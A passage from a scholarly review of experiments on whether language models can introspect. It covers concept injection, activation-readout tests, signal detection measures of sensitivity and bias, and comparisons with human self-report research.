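Lindsey tested how the models reached this judgment. A model could work out afresh what it would have said after reading the sentence, or it could use the activations it had computed while reading, which are still available as it processes later text and may represent the word it was about to say. Lindsey used concept injection to add a vector for "bread" to the activations for the sentence, before the forced answer. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional more often.

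The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Lindsey used several controls:

- **A vector for a different word.** The matching word had a larger effect, so the model was not just reacting to being disturbed.
- **A vector added later, while the model read the question about its answer.** This had no similar effect, so the injection did not simply make the model readier to agree that it had meant "bread".
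- **A request to copy out the sentence.** This was to make sure that the injection had not overwritten what the model had read.

An injection could still change what the model takes the sentence to be about without stopping it from copying the words. If the sentence now seems related to food, a model that works out its answer afresh will judge "bread" more reasonable. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that models remember a specific intention, and Lindsey accepts that they could be using anything between the original text and a finished plan to say a word. Either way, the model's answer depended on internal states that no reader of the conversation could see. The experiments with photographs could not show this about people, because the experimenters could change only the picture, not a person's memory of her choice.

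The model's new answer was also false, since the model had not chosen to say "bread". It had access to its own activations and used them to answer, but an experimenter had tampered with them.

Opus 4.1 also explained why it had thought of the injected word, much as people shown a face they had rejected explained why they had chosen it. One explanation was plausible and the model stood by it, but the one in the "bread" example was so far-fetched that the model backed away from it. The model had invented both, because the word had come from the experimenter. So the reasons a model gives for a word may not depend on its internal states, even when its claim that it meant the word does.

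Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, but many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. When Lindsey asked the model directly whether it noticed an injected thought, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through. Injections there did not make the model accept a forced word. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, and a model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on the other.

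## Tests that read or alter a model's activations

Nisbett and Wilson could change what their participants saw, but they could not measure or change the process inside a participant's head. Researchers can do both with a language model. Lindsey's "bread" experiment altered a model's activations without changing the text. Other researchers have read the activations without altering them, which gives them a correct answer to compare with the model's report.

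### Predicting labels computed from activations

In neurofeedback, a person watches a live measure of her own brain activity and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the idea to language models. They had Llama-3.1-8B read sentences in which someone describes doing something good or bad, and reduced the activations for each sentence to a single score:

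score = (n₁ × activation 1) + (n₂ × activation 2) + …

The list of multipliers (n₁, n₂ and so on), which researchers call a direction, determines what the score measures. Sentences with high scores got one label and the rest got another. The model then received a series of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. The prompt included no explanation of where the labels came from.

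For one set of labels, the researchers chose the direction that best separated good behavior from bad. For others, they used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these components had little to do with morality and no clear meaning. The model's predictions improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction and worst on the components with little variation. Li, Xiong and colleagues concluded that the model could monitor its activations, but only a small part of them.

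However, the model could have predicted the labels just by reading the sentences. After enough examples, anyone would notice that telling a crying baby "I love you" gets one label and telling it "I hate you" gets the other. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same doubt about people's correct reports.

### Classifiers that see only the words

Singh and colleagues shuffled the sentences' moral ratings before calculating the direction, to break its link with morality. The new direction was arbitrary, but the model's activations still determined every label, so a model that could monitor them might still have succeeded. Instead, the tested model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

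For the principal components, simple classifiers trained on a similar number of examples predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Their only input was the numbers that represent each word before the model relates it to the words around it, so predicting the labels did not require information about how the model went on to process the sentence.

The classifiers are a more convincing control than the arbitrary directions. A person can say whether she is angry, but not how active a random set of her brain cells is. A model might likewise have access only to states that mean something, in which case its failure on an arbitrary direction would be weak evidence about its access to meaningful states. The classifiers show directly that words are enough to predict the labels. They don't show that the model relied on words alone, and Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original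 results do not require privileged access.

### Conflicts between stored and supplied facts

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) chose a state that seems harder to guess from the text. They told models something false, for instance that an encyclopedia gives New York as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital. As the model reasoned about its answer, "Paris" from its training competed with "New York" from the prompt.

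To measure how strong each answer was, the researchers copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run. There the activations replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the researchers checked which city the model went on to mention. They repeated this test for many positions and layers:

strength of "Paris" = tests in which "Paris" appeared ÷ all tests

They sorted the strengths into low, medium and high. The models saw 30 labeled examples and had to predict the labels for other questions without answering them. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

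Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and the false capital, and nothing else from the prompt:

| Strength to predict | Model | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

They suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers learned from 450 examples rather than 30. But the models had already learned a lot about these names in training, and the labels can clearly be predicted without any information about the conflict.

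Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain this way. When the strengths differed between Llama and Gemma, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. A model that used only common knowledge about the names should have learned either set equally well. The advantage may still come from familiarity. If Llama met a name often in training, the name may be easy for it to process and may also tend to dominate its reasoning. Llama could then use the ease of processing as a private clue without detecting any conflict. As Singh and colleagues note, people also judge whether they have memorized something partly by how familiar it seems.

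Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added activations representing the false answer while the model made its prediction. Gemma then predicted "high" for the false answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%, while adding activations for an unrelated answer changed little. This shows that the prediction depended on how the model represented "New York". But a model that judged the strength from the name alone would also use that representation, so the result does not rule out this simpler explanation.

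### Changing a score while repeating a sentence

Li, Xiong and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. A model can raise a "moral" score by writing about something kind, which again requires no access to its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by having four models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score, which it had to maximize without knowing what the score measured.

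A classifier read the model's activations and scored them. In one version, more positive activations earned more points, in another, more negative ones did, and in a third, the scores were random. A model that could control its activations should have made them more positive in the first version than in the second. The researchers made 120 comparisons across models, layers and types of sentence. They measured both the activations and whether the model called the sentence positive or negative, with similar questions for sentences about morality and truth. The difference was significant and in the expected direction in 45 comparisons, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6.

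The design hides the target from anyone who reads the conversation, so it largely avoids the problem that Singh and colleagues identified. The scores themselves may still be a public clue, because they are good or bad news. With the sentiment sentences, the classifier's readings drifted upward in every version, so a model would have seen its scores rise when positive readings earned points and fall when they lost points. A run of good scores could make the activations more positive without the model controlling anything. This might help explain why 24 of the 45 differences came from the sentiment sentences.

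Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by using 42 scores, most with no obvious meaning, in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They first let models write any sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it could have learned from the feedback which sentences did well.

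When the researchers kept the sentence the same, seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, scores were slightly higher when the model was told to raise them than when it was told to lower them, even after the researchers subtracted the effect of the instructions. The largest difference was 1.8 points. This is evidence of a small effect that word choice cannot explain.

Both studies are mainly about control, and controlling a state is different from reporting it. A person might learn to slow her pulse by listening to a monitor but still be unable to say, without the monitor, when it is slow. Aoki and colleagues asked about the sentence, not about the model's activations.

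### Injecting a concept

Concept injection tests reports more directly. The researcher changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone, so nobody could tell from the prompt which trials have an injection. Lindsey made the vector for a concept by recording a model's activations on text about the concept and subtracting its activations on neutral text:

concept vector = activations on the concept − activations on neutral text

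new activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it noticed an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

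Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four criteria to count as introspective awareness:

1. **Accuracy:** The report correctly describes the internal state.
2. **Grounding:** The report depends on the state, so it would change if the state did.
3. **Internality:** The model does not work out the state from what it has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation:** The model registers something about the state before it describes it, and does not merely put the state into words.

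The fourth criterion excludes a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because an injection has made the word "love" more likely. This is partly why Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought, since there is no obvious reason why a vector for "love" should make "yes" more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the model meets the criterion.

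Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They often reported detecting something before mentioning the concept, so they could not have inferred the injection from their own words. The other Claude models succeeded less often. Lindsey stresses that the ability is very unreliable and that other details in the reports, such as a thought seeming "overly intense", may be invented.

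### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted only coherent answers because strong injections often produced nonsense. At its best layer, Qwen produced claims of detecting a thought in 53.9% of injected trials, and Llama did so in 31.7%.

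Neither model made a false claim in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). With so few trials, the true rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, which is still far below the detection rates.

The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen was right in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, but made up only 21.3% of them. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people make up explanations.

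The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the AI model that graded the answers had instructions to accept anything close in meaning, such as "hamburger" for "food". Nearly right guesses therefore counted as right, which left only guesses that were, almost by definition, unrelated to the injected concept to count as wrong. But the lenient grading also makes the low rates of correct naming more striking.

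Other experiments separated noticing from naming more directly:

- **A clue in the conversation.** In the standard setup, the model's first reply is "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the injected concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. The models evidently used the text to work out what the thought was about.
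- **Stopping the injection early.** When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply, it detected the injection about as often. But when they had injected into the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less. Continued injection seems to push the model towards the right word as it writes.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average. Correct ones took longer, about 43 words at one layer.

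If a model names an injected concept only because the injection makes that word more likely, the correct name is not evidence of introspection. Answering "yes" when asked whether it notices an injection is better evidence, provided that the answer is not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

### Questions about hands, cows and other models

Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked for other questions that injected models wrongly answer with "yes". The models mostly answered simple questions correctly, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. Oddly, though, Qwen said it had a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, which may be related to the apples.

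Qwen gave more false yes answers to absurd questions framed like the original experiment. The researchers told it, for example, that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel. Under the same conditions, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made any of these claims.

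In the most troubling control, the model read a conversation between a researcher and another model and had to judge whether a concept had been injected into the other model. The conversation stopped before the other model answered, so it contained no evidence either way. But at many layers, injecting a concept into the judging model led it to say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself.

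Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of their paper, but later decided that their analysis was incomplete. The earlier version seems to have explained some of the detection by inference, in which the model infers that something is wrong because the injection makes the prompt look unusual. They now think the answers at these layers come from a tendency to answer "yes" to questions framed this way, so they place little trust in the models' self-reports there. In Qwen, they rely instead on strong injections at layers 20 to 35, where it answers "yes" more often about itself.

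This is a sensible precaution, but it could hide some real detection. A person with a slight fever may complain that the room is hot because she has noticed a change in her own body and attributed it to the room. Similarly, a model with altered activations might detect the disturbance and use it to answer a question about another model. A "yes" would then be wrong, but it would still depend on the altered model's own state.

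### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

In Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual thing that happens, so a model can succeed by noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with a strange prompt and no injection. One such prompt began by telling the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it said must relate to sushi.

When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often called these prompts injections. Gemma-3-27B detected 10.9% of the real injections but mistook 48.5% of the strange prompts for injections. These mistakes are partly due to the limited choice of answers. If you're told that a researcher may plant a thought in your mind, and then that you can't stop thinking about sushi, "injection" is a reasonable answer when the only alternative is that nothing happened.

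It is fairer to give models a third option, that someone has manipulated the prompt. The models still did poorly. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

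Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama called the injections "prompt manipulation" almost as often as "injection". But when it said that something had happened, it chose "injection" more often after a real injection (52% of the time) than after a manipulated prompt (38%). This difference may not mean much, because results varied so much between concepts. With another wording, Llama performed near chance.

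When the prompt contained a page of demands to talk about one subject, Llama also said more than half the time that nothing had happened, even though it could have answered correctly just by reading the prompt. Some of its mistakes may come from misunderstanding what the researchers meant by manipulating a prompt, rather than from limited access to its activations.

In a simpler task, Lindsey injected a concept into Claude models while they read a sentence. The models could both copy out the sentence and name the concept with better-than-chance accuracy. They kept the two separate, but this does not show that they knew where either had come from.

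Singh and colleagues accept that a monitor could represent a state correctly without knowing its source. Anyone in Nisbett and Schachter's shock experiment who blamed palpitations on the pill had correctly noticed the palpitations but mistaken their cause. A model that calls a strange prompt an injection could be making the same kind of mistake. The three-way test therefore counts against the claim that models recognize injections as injections, but not the claim that they notice something about their own processing.

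### How one model detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tried to find out what happens inside a model when it answers "yes". They worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B and injected 500 concepts a little over halfway through its 62 layers. The model detected more than a third of the injections and made no false claims.

This ability appears only after a model is trained to be an assistant. A base model, trained only to continue text, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability appeared when developers trained the model to prefer some replies over others. Training the model only to imitate good replies did not produce the ability.

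Macar and colleagues tested whether certain concepts merely push the model towards "yes". If a single direction were responsible, injecting the difference between two concepts, such as bread minus justice, might produce a "yes", but the reverse, justice minus bread, should not. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both versions produced a "yes" 23.3% of the time. A single direction cannot explain why opposite changes can both trigger detection.

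They then traced a two-step process. In the layers just after the injection, very many features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, each respond to a particular kind of change. These suppress a smaller group of features in later layers, called gates, which normally favor the answer "No". When enough evidence carriers are active, the gates turn off and the model can say "yes".

The researchers tested this by resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' altered values into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer so that the model had to name a thought, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that noticing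 and naming are largely separate.

These results make it hard to dismiss the model's "yes" as a general reaction to disturbance. The gates respond to changes in many directions, as Singh and colleagues would expect of something that represents abnormal processing. But the individual parts look fairly ordinary. Many gates are active just before or during negative answers in normal text. Some evidence carriers respond to the injected concept's subject, such as geology for granite, and others respond to interjections and informal phrases. The process might represent "something is wrong with my processing", or it might only suppress a default answer of "No" when the activations don't fit the text.

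### What the report is about

Injection leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can show more directly than comparisons between models that a report depends on an internal state. It also makes it unlikely that causal bypassing explains a model's claim to have noticed something, though bypassing could still explain which concept the model names.

A "yes" that depends on the injection can still arise in several ways. The model may represent that someone has altered its activations, which is the possibility raised in the question. It may represent only that its present state is unusual, which would also explain why it confuses injections with strange prompts. Or it may represent nothing about itself and say "yes" because the injection has suppressed its usual "no". The model would answer Lindsey's question correctly in all three cases, but its answer would be about its own processing only in the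 first two.

Researchers could learn more by measuring the gates' activity while the model performs other tasks. If the same gates shut down during a strange prompt, they probably don't detect injections specifically. If the model also hedged its answers whenever they shut down, that would be the wider use of the signal that Singh and colleagues look for. Under Song and colleagues' definition, it also matters whether an outsider could detect the injection just as reliably with no more computation. A researcher who can read the activations might need only a simple classifier to do so.

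## Separating what is detected from what is admitted

The gates that Macar and colleagues found make "No" a model's default answer, so a model might detect more injections than it reports. Similarly, two people with equally good hearing can get different results on a hearing test if one presses the button at the slightest hint of a tone and the other waits until she is certain. The second person will miss more tones, and counting only misses will make her hearing seem worse.

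### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates what a person detects from what she admits to detecting. It assumes that every trial gives her some internal evidence, which varies because of noise. She says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity is how well the evidence separates trials with a signal from trials without one. Her response bias depends on where she sets the criterion.

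To estimate sensitivity, a researcher needs the hit rate (how often she says "yes" when there is a signal) and the false-alarm rate (how often she says "yes" when there isn't):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who says "yes" equally often with and without a signal has a d′ of 0. Compare a cautious person, who has 20% hits and 1% false alarms, with a bolder one, who has 77% hits and 23% false alarms:

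cautious: −0.842 − (−2.326) ≈ 1.48

bold: 0.739 − (−0.739) ≈ 1.48

The two people are equally sensitive to the signal, even though the cautious one rarely reports it. If the researcher gave them pairs of trials and asked which trial in each pair contained the signal, caution would matter much less, and the theory predicts that both people would be right about 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% in Lindsey's experiment therefore does not by itself indicate weak detection.

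The false-alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate, and small experiments measure it imprecisely. Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 trials without an injection on Qwen, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. At Qwen's best hit rate of 53.9%, d′ would be about 1.4 if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, and about 3.2 if it were 0.1%. So 30 trials are enough to show that Qwen could detect something, but not how well.

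The formula also assumes that the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, which a researcher can't test with a single pair of rates. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes an alternative. The researcher varies the payoffs for hits and false alarms to shift the criterion, measures both rates at each criterion, and plots them as a curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without this assumption.

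### What makes a good test of awareness

Research on unconscious influence has the same problem whenever a stimulus affects someone's behavior but she says she didn't see it. She may have been unaware of it, or she may have seen it too faintly to be willing to say so. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* describes testing a person twice with identical stimuli, once with instructions that make her reluctant to say "visible" and once with instructions that make her more willing. Her reports of some stimuli would change from "invisible" to "visible", but it is hard to believe that her experience of them would change too.

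Newell and Shanks proposed four criteria for an adequate measure of awareness:

- **Reliability:** Things that don't affect the behavior, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the measure either.
- **Relevance:** The questions should be about the information that actually drives the behavior.
- **Immediacy:** The researcher should ask during the behavior or as soon as possible afterwards.
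- **Sensitivity:** People should get good conditions for remembering, such as the same cues they had when they acted. (This is a different use of the word from sensitivity as measured by d′.)

By these standards, the stocking study has a reliability problem, because shoppers may have been embarrassed, and the mood diaries have an immediacy problem. Immediacy is easy to achieve with a language model, but reliability is harder because training can change a model's self-reports without changing what it detects.

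A test can meet all four criteria and still be too small to detect awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) cites an analysis of 67 experiments in which people searched for a target on a screen and got faster at displays that repeated. None of the experiments found significant awareness of the repetition, but the combined data showed it. The average awareness test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect.

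### Selecting people who seem unaware

When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often analyze only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If these people's behavior still shows the influence, the researchers conclude that the influence was unconscious. Shanks argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because of regression to the mean.

*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* explains the problem with food additives. Suppose their true toxicity averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the measuring equipment adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher picks the five additives with the lowest readings, which average 36.4. Some of them got onto the list because the equipment happened to read too low, so their true average is higher:

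share of variation that is real = 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8

true average = 50 − 0.8 × (50 − 36.4) ≈ 39.1

People who score lowest on an awareness test do so partly because of bad luck. Shanks simulated 200 people whose behavior and awareness scores both came from a single store of knowledge, plus random error, so nobody had separate unconscious knowledge. But those with awareness scores of zero or less averaged 64 on the behavioral measure, where chance was 0 and the whole group averaged 101. The usual analysis would have mistaken this for an unconscious effect.

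The same thing may have happened in a well-known experiment by Clark and Squire, in which people learned to blink when a sound signaled a puff of air to the eye. People who correctly answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions about the timing were counted as unaware. They still learned to blink in time when the sound and the puff overlapped, but not when the two were separate. According to Shanks, awareness scores were almost unrelated to blinking in the first case and strongly related in the second (a correlation of about .7). Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, because people selected for low awareness scores will be close to average at blinking if the two are unrelated. Shanks admits that this doesn't explain why the correlations differed. Some of these people may really have been unaware, but selecting them this way can't show it.

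A second awareness test would help. People who are really unaware should score at chance again, while those who scored at chance only through bad luck should do better. This works only if the test is reasonably reliable, and many awareness tests aren't. In a 2018 study of memory suppression, the awareness test's reliability was only .15.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy

A researcher can ask people how confident they are in each answer instead of asking whether they noticed something. If they are usually right when confident and often wrong when unsure, they seem to know something about their own performance. But Singh and colleagues note that this pattern can occur without second-order monitoring, a process that represents the person's own judgment.

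Suppose someone judges whether a faint pattern is drifting left or right. Her evidence averages +1 when the pattern drifts right and −1 when it drifts left, with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "right" if the evidence is above 0 and "left" if it is below, which makes her correct 84% of the time. If she says she is confident whenever the evidence is above +1 or below −1, she will be correct about 96% of the time when she is confident and 72% when she isn't. Her confidence predicts her accuracy, but it depends only on the strength of the evidence about the pattern, so she doesn't need to monitor how she reached her answer. A language model could likewise express confidence whenever one answer is much more probable than the others.

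Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy have other problems. A very modest person might rate every answer as a guess, which would hide any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence also separates right from wrong answers better on easy tasks. Maniscalco and Lau developed meta-d′ to correct for both problems. From a person's d′ and response bias, signal detection theory predicts how well her confidence would separate right from wrong answers if she made perfect use of the evidence. The researcher works backwards from her actual ratings to find the d′ at which a perfect rater's confidence would separate them equally well. This is her meta-d′, and Fleming and Lau call the ratio meta-d′/d′ her metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind her answers was lost when she rated her confidence.

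The woman judging the pattern would have a ratio of 1, because she uses the same evidence to judge the pattern and to rate her confidence. So even a ratio of 1 doesn't show second-order monitoring. Meta-d′ measures how much useful information reaches the confidence rating, but not what kind of process carries it there. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes Fleming and Daw's proposal that a separate second-order process produces confidence, but testing it requires comparing detailed models with and without such a process.

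A low ratio is also ambiguous. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who vividly hallucinates a target and confidently reports it. The experimenter counts this as a confident mistake, although she described her experience correctly. Meta-d′ compares confidence with what was on the screen, and nobody has an independent record of what she experienced.

### Models that training teaches to deny or to claim

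A model that has learned in training to deny having inner states would have few hits and few false alarms, and one that has learned to claim them would have many of both. Comparing the two rates exposes a model that always claims inner states, but it can't reveal a hidden ability to detect them in a model that always denies them. Such a model has no hits and no false alarms whether it detects everything or nothing, so the researcher has to find some way to make it say "yes" more often.

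Macar and colleagues removed refusal directions, which are patterns in the activations that lead a model to decline requests. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The increase in detection may reflect only a change in response bias, meaning that the model became readier to report injections but no better at detecting them. The rates after removal give a d′ of about 1.8. A model with the same d′ and a hit rate of 10.8% would make a false alarm about once in 850 trials, which an experiment could easily record as 0%. Whether or not the model's sensitivity also improved, the original 10.8% understated what it could detect.

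### A "yes" that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried to measure the hidden answer directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking whether it detected an injected thought. To answer correctly, the model had to use what remained of its earlier activations. The researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes", averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's vector.

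In the basic version, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt, which explained how a model could draw on its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. But the same document had a very different effect on Llama-3.3-70B:

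| Model and prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" after injection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, no document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B, document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 |
| Llama-70B, document | 97% | about 73% | −1.3 |

Llama's 73% is calculated from its reported accuracy of 37.9%, which is averaged over trials with and without an injection. The d′ values are rough because they come from averages over many concepts. Llama was 75.2% accurate without the document, so encouragement to introspect seems to have led it to claim an injection almost regardless of whether there was one.

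For Qwen, the document did more than relax the criterion. If d′ had also been 2.2 without the document, a model with a 0.2% false-alarm rate should have reported about 23% of the injections, but Qwen reported 0.3%. The document may have helped Qwen understand what to look for. Or, without it, something late in the computation may have produced a "no" regardless of what the model had detected. In that case d′ would be misleading too, since it corrects for caution but not for that kind of denial.

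Work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility. They used the logit lens, which treats the activations at a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them into word probabilities. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. After an injection, signs of a "yes" appeared around layer 48, and its probability approached 100% by about layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to deny unusual abilities, but they didn't test this. Models might also say "no" because AI systems in their training text rarely report such things, or because the question is so unfamiliar.

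Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used several controls:

- **Questions with obvious answers.** The injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.
- **Questions that models find confusing.** On questions such as whether snakes have eyelids, it rose by up to 25.8 points. This is less than the 39.1 points for the question about injection with the document, but with some other documents the confusing questions shifted more.
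- **Random noise of the same size.** This raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.
- **Other documents.** With an accurate description of the injection, accuracy was 70% with the document on introspection and at most 57% with filler text, a cheerful piece about gardening or a history of human introspection.

The controls make a general shift towards answering "yes" unlikely, although the results on the confusing questions suggest that injection has some effect whenever the model is unsure. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% without a document and highest, at 84%, with meaningless filler. This question is easier to answer without introspection, because an injected concept might simply be prominent. When the researchers falsely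 told the model that they had fine-tuned it, it did about as well as when they described the intervention truthfully, so it evidently couldn't tell what they had done.

### Does a hidden signal count as access?

The activations also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave Qwen a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order, asked which one had been injected, and read the probabilities of the digits at layer 62. They scored the result by mutual information, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. With the accurate description, the score was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection.

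Some of the success rates need the same correction as hit rates. At layer 62, "programming" was the top answer almost every time the researchers injected it, with an average probability of 99.7%, but it also got about 36% when they injected something else. "Love" got only 39% when it was injected, but less than 1% when it wasn't. "Death" got a lower probability when it was injected than when something else was.

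These readings show that traces of the concept survive, as expected, since the researchers injected it. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In fact, the readings contained the most information about the concept, 1.66 bits, with a prompt under which the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

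The hidden "yes" is better evidence because it is more than a trace of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in the two larger models they tested. When these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On simple questions whose correct answer was "no", injection lowered this ratio. But a ratio that starts close to zero can rise a thousandfold and still favor "no". A "yes" that the logit lens shows at layer 60 might also be a first guess that later layers correct, much as a person may briefly think she heard her name and then decide that she didn't.

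It seems reasonable to say that a model has access to a state if the information can reach its reports under some ordinary prompt that doesn't give away the answer. Qwen meets this standard with the document, since its answer depends on the injection. The basic version shows only that the information is present and that the model isn't using it to answer. A researcher who can find the information only with the logit lens is studying the activations from outside, and could do so without asking the model anything.

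### Choosing the best layer after seeing the results

Researchers who inject concepts usually try many layers and strengths and report the combination that works best. Luck has probably inflated the detection rate for that combination. Suppose a researcher tests 75 combinations, with 50 trials each, and the model's true detection rate is 10% in all of them. The best combination will typically show a rate of about 20%, but repeating the test at that setting would give around 10%.

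The size of this error depends on the number of trials and on how much the settings really differ. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' highest figures, 84% accuracy and 1.66 bits, are each the best result from 24 prompts and may be somewhat too high. But the worst prompt still gave 0.52 bits, so choosing the best one can't explain the whole effect. Singh and colleagues also picked the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, but they then ran new trials at those settings, which removes the bias.

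Choosing settings because a control looks clean is even more like choosing people who seem unaware. Lederman and Mahowald did this when they based their later experiments on layers where an injected model rarely answered "yes" about another model. Some of those layers may have looked clean partly by chance. If so, the injected model would give more false "yes" answers about the other model on new trials, and its apparent advantage in judging itself would shrink. Researchers could check this by choosing the layers using half of the concepts, then repeating both questions at those layers with the other half.

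## A test that keeps the rival explanations apart

Most experiments on models' self-reports rule out only some explanations of a correct report. Tang and colleagues overwrote the activation of a neuron to check that a model's reports depended on it. They did not train a different model to give the same reports, and they point out that a test of privileged access would require this. A single experiment could combine the controls from several studies. The hotel experiment below illustrates how, using invented numbers except where they come from a named study.

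### Planting a preference and then changing it

Researchers invent 450 hotel guests and give each one five random weights, for price, noise, room size, distance from the center and the age of the building. Because the weights are random, about half the guests like noise. The researchers fine-tune a model, A, on 50 choices by each guest without ever stating the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their characters. They then estimate weights from A's new choices, since A may not have learned the original weights exactly. They need few choices for this if they record the probability A assigns to each option. Atkinson and colleagues used only 16 decisions per character, because a 98% preference for one hotel gives more information about the weights than a 52% preference, even though both lead to the same choice.

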